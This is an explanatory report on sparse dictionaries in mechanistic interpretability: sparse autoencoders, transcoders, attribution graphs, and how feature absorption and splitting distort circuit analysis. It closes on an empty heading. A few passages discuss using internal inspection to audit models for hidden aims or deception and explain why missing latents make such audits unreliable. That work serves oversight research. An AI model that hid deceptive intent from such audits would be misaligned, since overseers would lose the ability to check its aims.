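# Feature absorption, splitting and seed instability in sparse dictionaries, and what they do to circuit analysis

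## Sparse dictionaries and the circuits built from them

A sparse dictionary is a very long, learned list of directions. Researchers use it to express each piece of a neural network's internal activity as a sum of a few of those directions. People can often label a direction ("the word *digital*", "about to say *basketball*"), even though they couldn't interpret the raw numbers. Circuit analysis takes the labelled directions as its units and describes the chain of causes among them that leads from an input to an output. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a model's internal computation as well as its answers. Sparse dictionaries have known, systematic faults, which carry over to the circuit descriptions built from them.

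### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, and it can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most of these numbers, loosely called neurons, do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

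The usual explanation is that the concepts a model represents, called features, lie along directions in activation space that need not line up with single neurons. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activation extends along that feature's direction. When several features are present, their contributions add.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these directions to represent more than *n* features, an arrangement called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each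 feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, in that one feature's presence makes its neighbours look slightly present too. This does little harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons to represent each one separately, and some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. Bricken and colleagues were themselves agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. This doubt makes it hard to judge how accurate a dictionary is, because there may be no true list of features to compare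 it with.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is roughly right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn the list. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

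Each entry of $z$ is one latent. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, or "fires", and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the dictionary's size, or width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. L0 is the average number of latents active per input.

Many circuit papers call the latents "features". This report uses "latent" for a unit the dictionary learns and "feature" for something the model represents, because how well the two match is in dispute.

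Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Penalising the count of active latents would be more direct, but almost any tiny change to the weights leaves the count the same, so its gradient can't guide training. SAEs usually fix each decoder direction at length one because, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could otherwise shrink every latent's value and stretch the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

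A small example shows what the loss rewards. Take a two-number activation, $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, and three latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the biases be zero, let each encoder row equal its decoder direction, and set $\lambda = 0.1$. The encoder scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If all three latents stay on, the reconstruction is $(2.4, 3.2)$, double what it should be, and the loss is $4 + 0.48 = 4.48$. Two other codes rebuild $x$ perfectly:

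| Values of the three latents | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0, 0, 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The single latent has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. This would be true even if the model represented two separate features along the first two directions and both happened to be present, because the loss depends only on reconstruction error and sparsity, regardless of what the model represents.

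The function $f$ determines which scores are kept. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. JumpReLU keeps only scores above a threshold learned for each latent, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest positive scores. The choice also affects how strongly the remaining latents activate. In the example above, lowering every score by 1.6 before applying ReLU would silence the first two latents but also cut the third from 2.0 to 0.4. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8, or TopK with *k* = 1, would silence the same two and leave the third at 2.0. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) pairs JumpReLU with a penalty on L0 itself, and uses an artificial gradient for scores close to the threshold to supply the missing training signal.

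### Transcoders

A circuit has to describe how one state of the network leads to the next, but an SAE describes only a single state. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. If one SAE is placed before an MLP and another after it, a latent in the first affects a latent in the second through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of that effect changes from input to input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent in one prompt. That prompt alone doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish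 surnames always do.

A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The direct effect of an early transcoder latent on a later one at the same token is the early latent's value times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder row. Only the value depends on the input, since the dot product is fixed once training ends. Transcoder latents seem to be about as interpretable as SAE latents. In a blind examination of 50 latents of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

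Transcoders of this kind, one for each MLP, are called per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. They chose transcoders because SAEs "decompose representations rather than computations". The cross-layer design also shortens explanations. A concept that persists through several layers often needs a new PLT latent at each layer, and a single CLT latent can replace them all. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

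Researchers can still build circuits from SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did so for subject–verb agreement in a model with 70 million parameters, using gradients to estimate how much each latent and each link mattered. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, because their circuits also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and each error is a whole vector that can carry far more information than one neuron.

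### From a dictionary to a circuit account

Circuit tracing with transcoders follows a fixed series of steps. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that handles most of these steps but not the first, which takes a lot of compute.

The first step is to train the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLTs on the two models had L0s of 88 and 235 and normalised reconstruction errors of 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively. They estimated that training a CLT for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, would take roughly 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. That much compute is a good reason to avoid training the same dictionary twice.

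Researchers next label each latent. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look at which output tokens it makes more or less likely. A person or another language model then writes a short description, which can be wrong even in easy cases. Ameisen and colleagues, working from text examples, thought one latent stood for sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

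The third step is to analyse a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". They first form a replacement model by substituting the CLT's predictions for the MLP outputs. The best replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original only about half the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original predicted easily. They therefore build a *local* replacement model for the prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add the CLT's error back at each layer. The local model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it does so by construction, so the match is not evidence that the latents are the right units.

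The local replacement model yields an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for the parts the CLT failed to predict. The weight of an edge between two latents is the first latent's value times the strength of their connection on this prompt, and the weights of the edges into a latent sum to its score before the threshold. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

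Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there, with nothing to label. This sometimes makes the analysis fail, as when Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the fourth step is to prune it, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The choice of threshold is subjective. For another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236.

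The researchers then group similar nodes into "supernodes". For example, three latents fire on the word "Digital", each in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, so the researchers group the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues do the grouping by hand because they found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

The remaining graph is small enough to describe in words. In the account of the acronym "DAG", latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents for outputting each word's first letter in the right position, and those feed latents for outputting "DAG". Finally, the researchers test the account by changing a supernode's values inside the original model and checking whether later latents and the output shift as predicted.

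### Upstream errors

An upstream error is a distortion that arises in the first of these steps, training the dictionary, and affects every later step that uses the dictionary's latents. There are three main kinds. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent represents its direction instead. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrower latents in place of one latent from a smaller dictionary. Seed instability means that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random initializations learn different latents.

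Error nodes don't protect against these problems. They measure how much of an activation the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and a dictionary can reconstruct an activation perfectly with the wrong latents. In the two-number example, both codes had zero reconstruction error, but one would add two nodes to a graph and the other would add a single, different node. A latent that is wrongly inactive is even harder to notice, because attribution graphs show only active latents by default.

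Such gaps are a practical problem when checking a model for hidden aims. Barez and colleagues say that looking inside a model is most needed in cases such as detecting intentions that don't show in its outputs and proving that it lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. An auditor might search a model's active latents for a label like "deceiving the user", but finding none is reassuring only if such a latent exists and would have fired when the model was being deceptive.

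## Absorption: the "starts with S" latent that is silent on "short"

Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, answers S when asked for the first letter of "short". One SAE for the model's layer 3 has a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S, so the obvious label is "starts with S", but the latent does not fire on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They reproduced it in a toy model, proved that it can lower the training loss, and found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

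### A toy model with one dependent feature

Some features imply others. The word "short" starts with S, and a pig is a mammal. The general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child. The parent is present whenever the child is, and can also occur alone.

Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations out of four features. The features were perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. Feature 0 was present in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each. The SAE had four latents, matching the number of features, and an ordinary L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly.

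The researchers then changed one thing. Feature 1 still occurred in 5% of activations, but only ever alongside feature 0. Two of the latents changed:

| Latent | When it fires | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | Feature 0 present, feature 1 absent | Feature 0 |
| Child latent | Feature 1 present | Feature 0 + feature 1 |
| The other two | Own feature present | Own feature |

The parent latent's decoder direction still matches feature 0 perfectly, but its encoder fails to activate it on one in five of feature 0's occurrences. Someone who looked only at the direction, or at the inputs where the latent fires, would label it "feature 0" and not notice these failures.

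### Why sparsity pays for the hole

If the parent's direction is $p$ and the child's is $c$, the activation when both features are present is $x = p + c$. Two dictionaries can reconstruct $x$ perfectly. One has a latent for each direction, with an L1 of 2 and an L0 of 2. The other has a merged latent along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, with an L1 of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and an L0 of 1. This is the same tradeoff as in the earlier two-number example.

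The merged latent does not increase the loss on other inputs. When the parent occurs alone, both dictionaries use the parent latent at a value of 1. The merged latent would wrongly add some of $p$ if the child occurred without the parent, but that never happens. At the toy model's frequencies, absorption lowers the average L1 of these two latents from 0.30 to 0.27 and their average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25. These reductions are small, but no term in the loss penalizes absorption.

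The proof by Chanin and colleagues follows the loss along a path from no absorption to full absorption. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the encoder rows $e$ and decoder directions $d$ of the two latents:

$$e_1 = p - \delta c, \quad d_1 = p, \qquad e_2 = c, \quad d_2 = c + \delta p$$

If only the parent is present, the latents take the values 1 and 0 and the reconstruction is $p$. If both features are present, the values are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$. It is exact for every $\delta$. The average sparsity penalty, leaving out the factor $\lambda$, is

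$$q_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + q_{\text{parent only}}$$

where each $q$ is the probability of that combination. The penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, provided the two features ever occur together, so the loss is lowest at full absorption.

The L1 penalty in this proof falls from 2 to 1 because $d_2$ can grow longer than one. With the usual fixed length of one, the second latent's value becomes $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the total is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. The conclusion therefore holds, but with a smaller reduction. A more serious limit is that the proof only ranks dictionaries along this one path, without showing that training will find the path or that no better dictionary lies off it. The evidence for that is the toy model, where training did reach full absorption.

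Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained without one on 12 features, two of them parent and child. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents per input across a batch. Because that number is limited, merging two features into one latent leaves room for another feature and improves the reconstruction.

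### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little in the toy model, the parent latent no longer switched off cleanly:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A merged latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio. The values in the table fit a latent that adds about 0.78 of the parent for each unit of the child. If the activation contains less of the parent than that, the parent latent is off. If it contains more, the parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference, which is called partial absorption. An attribution graph would include the parent latent in the middle two cases but greatly understate the parent's contribution.

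A looser hierarchy also produces partial absorption. In another run, the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The merged latent then contained less of the parent's direction, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

### Latents 6510 and 1085

Researchers looking for absorption in a real model need a feature they can check for without using a dictionary. First letters are convenient because the spelling of a word shows the right answer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activation at the new word's token in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. For each letter they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, which gave them a direction for features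 such as "starts with S" without using an SAE.

They compared the probes with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the model. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe and scored it by F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (of the tokens the latent fires on, the share that start with the letter) with recall (of the tokens that start with the letter, the share the latent fires on). No SAE did as well as the probes.

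In a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the best "starts with S" latent was number 6510, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was off for "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word ("short", "SHORT"), was on. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly (presumably compared with 6510 on other S words, since 6510 is off here), so it adds roughly as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction as 6510 normally would.

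A similarity of 0.12 could be an accident that has no effect on the model's answer, so the researchers tested it by ablation. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for the right letter changed relative to its average score for the wrong ones. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so only the missing latent could change the answer. Removing latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while no other latent's effect came near 0.5. After they took out only the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on spelling information in latent 1085, even though a person would probably label that latent "the word *short*".

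The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for a different letter at its usual strength. This often worked with the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, but the averages combined words for which the answer changed completely with words for which it didn't change at all. Absorption would produce this result, although other faults in the latents could too.

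### Measuring the absorption rate

The metric that Chanin and colleagues devised automates the case study for all 26 letters:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best single latent, and add another if it raises a classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. This step keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is off. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
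3. Estimate the ablation effect of every latent on each of these tokens. The token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. The researchers picked the thresholds by inspecting examples. They judged that values from 0.01 to 0.05 would be acceptable for the first threshold, 0 to 0.05 for the second, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the third.

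The metric stops working after layer 17. By about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has already copied the spelling information from the word to the position where the model gives its answer, so zeroing a latent at the word changes nothing, whether or not absorption has occurred. In earlier layers the metric probably undercounts absorption. It misses tokens where the main latent fires even faintly, which excludes all partial absorption, and tokens where the absorption is spread across two or more latents.

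Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, revised the metric to include these cases. They had looked through examples by hand and found that in some SAEs most absorption was of the kinds that the original leaves out. Their version drops the ablation and measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. Latent $i$, with value $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot w$, where $w$ is the probe direction. Let $M$ be the sum for the main latents and $A$ the sum for all other latents with a positive contribution. If the probe is right about the token and $M$ falls short of the activation's own projection onto $w$, the token's score is

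$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the activation's projection is 10, the main latent supplies 2, and other latents supply 6. The token scores 0.75. Under the original metric it would score nothing, because the main latent is on.

The revised metric works at every layer, but it does not show that the model uses what the metric measures. It is also permissive, because the settings in SAEBench allow any number of latents to count towards $A$, however slight their similarity to the probe. In a crowded activation space, many latents will overlap with the probe direction by chance, so part of the score is probably interference.

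An absorption figure means little without the name of its metric, because counting partial absorption changes the result a lot. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption both ways on an SAE for the open model Mistral-7B. The main latents were effectively off, and another latent fired in their place, on 17.0% of tokens. The average fractional score, which counts partial absorption, was 66.1%.

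### Width and sparsity

Both metrics give the same trends. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in the wider of two dictionary sizes and in SAEs with a lower L0. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The loss argument would predict these trends. A latent for "short" can absorb "starts with S" only if the dictionary has room for it, and wider dictionaries have more latents for single words. A lower L0 means fewer latents are active per token, which increases the pressure to turn the "starts with S" latent off when the "short" latent is on.

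Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in one that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. It also worsened with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. Over the same range, wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and a language model given a short description of each latent predicted more accurately where it would fire. A researcher who chose a dictionary on those two measures would tend to choose one with more absorption.

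The trends were different in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its weaker grasp of spelling. If they are right, a low absorption score in a small model may reflect the model more than the dictionary.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but also lowers precision. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope had high precision and low recall at low L0, but at high L0 they had high recall and low precision, firing on many words that began with other letters. Chanin and colleagues got the best average F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best value also depended on the letter, so no single L0 suits every feature in a dictionary.

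### Overlap instead of hierarchy

The proof assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. This is true of latent 1085, because every variant of "short" starts with S. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) that the assumption is usually false. They ran 36 of the SAEBench SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on about 169,000 tokens and recorded which tokens each latent fired on. Of the 7,067 absorbing latents, none fired only on tokens where the parent latent also fired.

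That result is close to guaranteed, because absorbing latents are defined as those that fire where the parent latent is off. More tellingly, they also found that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire don't start with the letter. In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and a single latent accounted for 306. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. The main latent was also a loose match for "starts with S", and was closer to "S near the start". Neither concept contains the other, and the SAE uses the narrower one where they overlap.

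So the simple loss argument doesn't fully explain these cases. If the "st" latent always adds some "starts with S", it does so wrongly on "RestController", which worsens the reconstruction unless other latents cancel the error. In the toy model, a 5% rate of exceptions was enough to weaken absorption. In TopK SAEs, the parent latent can also go silent without the hole in the encoder seen in the toy model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that its encoder score was usually positive on the absorbed tokens, but that enough other latents scored higher to fill all *k* places.

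They also found that absorption did not cause most of the misses. Other latents had absorbed only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed. Some ReLU SAEs with a low L0 had no latent for the letter, and in other cases the model represented the letter weakly. The main latents missed 327 Indonesian verb forms that the probe classified correctly, and other latents had absorbed only 7 of them. A missing node in a circuit is therefore poor evidence of absorption until someone has found the latent that absorbed the feature.

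Absorption can also involve many latents. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most represented single words or word stems, often together with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Restoring the full "starts with H" feature by hand would require finding dozens of latents whose labels have nothing to do with spelling.

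### When one parent latent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when absorption gives the lower loss, but uses "absorption" in a different sense. In its model, each child direction is the parent direction $v$ plus a detail of its own, $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of that detail. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ are all perpendicular to each other and have length one. When $k$ children are present together, the activation is their sum. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent.

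The formula compares two codes:

- One latent for each child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses every child's detail, an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The parent latent alone is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which for two or more children means

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

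With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. The shared latent becomes more favorable as the number of children increases.

In this kind of absorption the parent latent survives and the children disappear, whereas on "short" the child latent survives and the parent doesn't fire. A parent latent that replaces its children also leaves a reconstruction error, which would show up in an error node, while the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe can leave none. HiPACE's alternative to absorption, one latent per child, uses directions that already contain the parent's, which is very nearly what Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

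The formula also doesn't explain the case of a single word. With $k = 1$, the loss is $\alpha^2 + \lambda$ for the parent latent and $\lambda$ for the child latent, so the parent never has the lower loss. In their appendix, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues distinguish three meanings of absorption and state that the theorem doesn't predict the kind in which a latent fails to fire on some members of its concept.

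Their evidence from a real model is mixed, even under their own definition. The formula matched all 30 synthetic settings to within 15%, but that test compared the two codes directly, without training an SAE. TopK SAEs trained on similar data came close to the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings. For Pythia-160M, they had preregistered a test on families of words, such as a category and its members, which required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. They got +0.41 and traced most of it to the sizes of the families. They then developed a different measure on the same families and applied it unchanged to new ones, where the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. This was a fair test of the new measure, but the original prediction still failed. The new result also provides little information about how often a "starts with S" latent will be silent.

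### Beyond first letters

The loss argument applies to any pair of features in which one implies the other, and such pairs are common outside spelling too. However, Chanin and colleagues and SAEBench both tested for absorption in language models only on the first-letter task.

Dalili and Mahdavi ran the broadest test so far, extending the fractional metric to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used ordinary text containing members of these families, and SAEs with 24,576 latents trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 768-dimensional activations. Of the three standard SAE designs they tried, the best had a mean absorption of 46.4%. So for a typical member of a family, latents other than the family's main ones supplied nearly half of the SAE's representation of the family.

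That figure needs caution because the three designs were baselines for a new kind of dictionary proposed by Dalili and Mahdavi, and the metric is the one that counts partial absorption generously. Some of the families may also not be simple hierarchies. The same paper shows that Mistral-7B arranges the months in a ring, which takes at least two dimensions. An SAE with one direction per latent needs several latents to cover the ring, and a metric based on a single "month" direction could count this as absorption. Still, the results make it unlikely that absorption is limited to spelling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a related problem with groups of words related by meaning in Gemma 2 2B. Lists such as weekdays and months had their own latents, but 60% of the time these fell outside the latent for the wider group, such as "time", compared with 13% for random subsets of the same groups.

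All of these measurements start from a list of tokens known to have the feature. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such lists exist for only a small part of what a language model represents. Researchers can compute an absorption rate for the letter S because they can check every word in the vocabulary. To do the same for the auditor's "deceiving the user" latent, they would first need a reliable set of activations from a model deceiving someone.

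## Splitting: what changes when the dictionary grows

Base64 is a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that seemed to fire on all base64 text. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three that covered the same text. One fired mostly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes readable text. The third latent's rule wasn't obvious until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. With 16,384 latents, many more than three covered base64. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

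The narrower latents can differ in their effects as well as in what triggers them. A single-digit token in a base64 string is never followed by another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. So the digit latent favours digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower latent from a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine-learning text, favours "dataset" and "classifier".

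Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some idealised set of features, and that a smaller one would represent about the same things less specifically. If so, the exact width would matter little, and a small dictionary would be a useful summary of the model. But in their own examples, some latents merged as well as split as the dictionary grew.

### Detecting a split

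Splits can also show up within a single dictionary. In a layer-0 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with an uppercase "L".

They detected such pairs with a sparse probe, a classifier that may use only *k* latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero. They then kept the *k* latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone, for each *k* from 1 to 15. They counted an added latent as a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03, as in their absorption metric. They chose this threshold after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. F1 jumped between one latent and two for the letter L but hardly changed for N. By this measure, splits were more common in SAEs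 with a lower L0.

A jump in F1 shows only that the second latent adds information about the letter. A latent that had absorbed a large block of L words might produce the same jump, so whether a case counts as splitting or absorption depends partly on the threshold. Chanin and colleagues do not consider the L pair a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and some tasks may need the distinction.

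### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether an SAE of any width yields a unique, complete list of atomic units, meaning units that aren't made up of others. They tested completeness with a method called stitching.

Leask and colleagues add the contribution of a latent from a large SAE to the reconstruction of a small SAE trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the small SAE already represented that information, and adding the latent counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace the corresponding latents in the small SAE instead of being added alongside them.

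Trying every combination would take too much computation, so latents were sorted by decoder direction. In GPT-2 Small, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. In Gemma 2 2B, a threshold of 0.4 worked, so the threshold is a rule of thumb specific to each set of SAEs.

The smallest GPT-2 SAE had 768 latents and the largest had 98,304. The second smallest had 1,536, of which 657 were novel relative to the smallest. Adding these novel latents to the smallest SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the smallest SAE's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. One of them fires on "make sure", and its similarity to the closest directions in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and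 2.70 elsewhere. The gap is only half as large for the 1,536-latent SAE. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain so many novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

To swap the reconstruction latents, they linked each one to every latent in the smaller SAE that exceeded the threshold, then exchanged each linked group as a whole. Almost every swap lowered L0. The effect on reconstruction is less clear because the main text reports an average improvement, while an appendix reports that swaps generally increase the error.

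In some groups, one latent from the small SAE corresponded to two narrower ones, which is ordinary splitting. In others, a single latent from the large SAE resembled several from the small one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Given three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn all nine combinations and use only one, which is sparser but leaves it without a latent for "blue".

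### Taking "Einstein" apart

If latents in large SAEs are combinations, it should be possible to break them down. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent SAE. About four meta-latents were active per direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The last is what absorption of a first letter would produce. To test the decompositions more broadly, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

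The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones contain.

It is weaker evidence that "Einstein" is nothing more than its parts. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 44.53% could include something specific to each latent. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary, with the usual faults. For example, it decomposed the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

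### Why a sparsity penalty favours narrow latents

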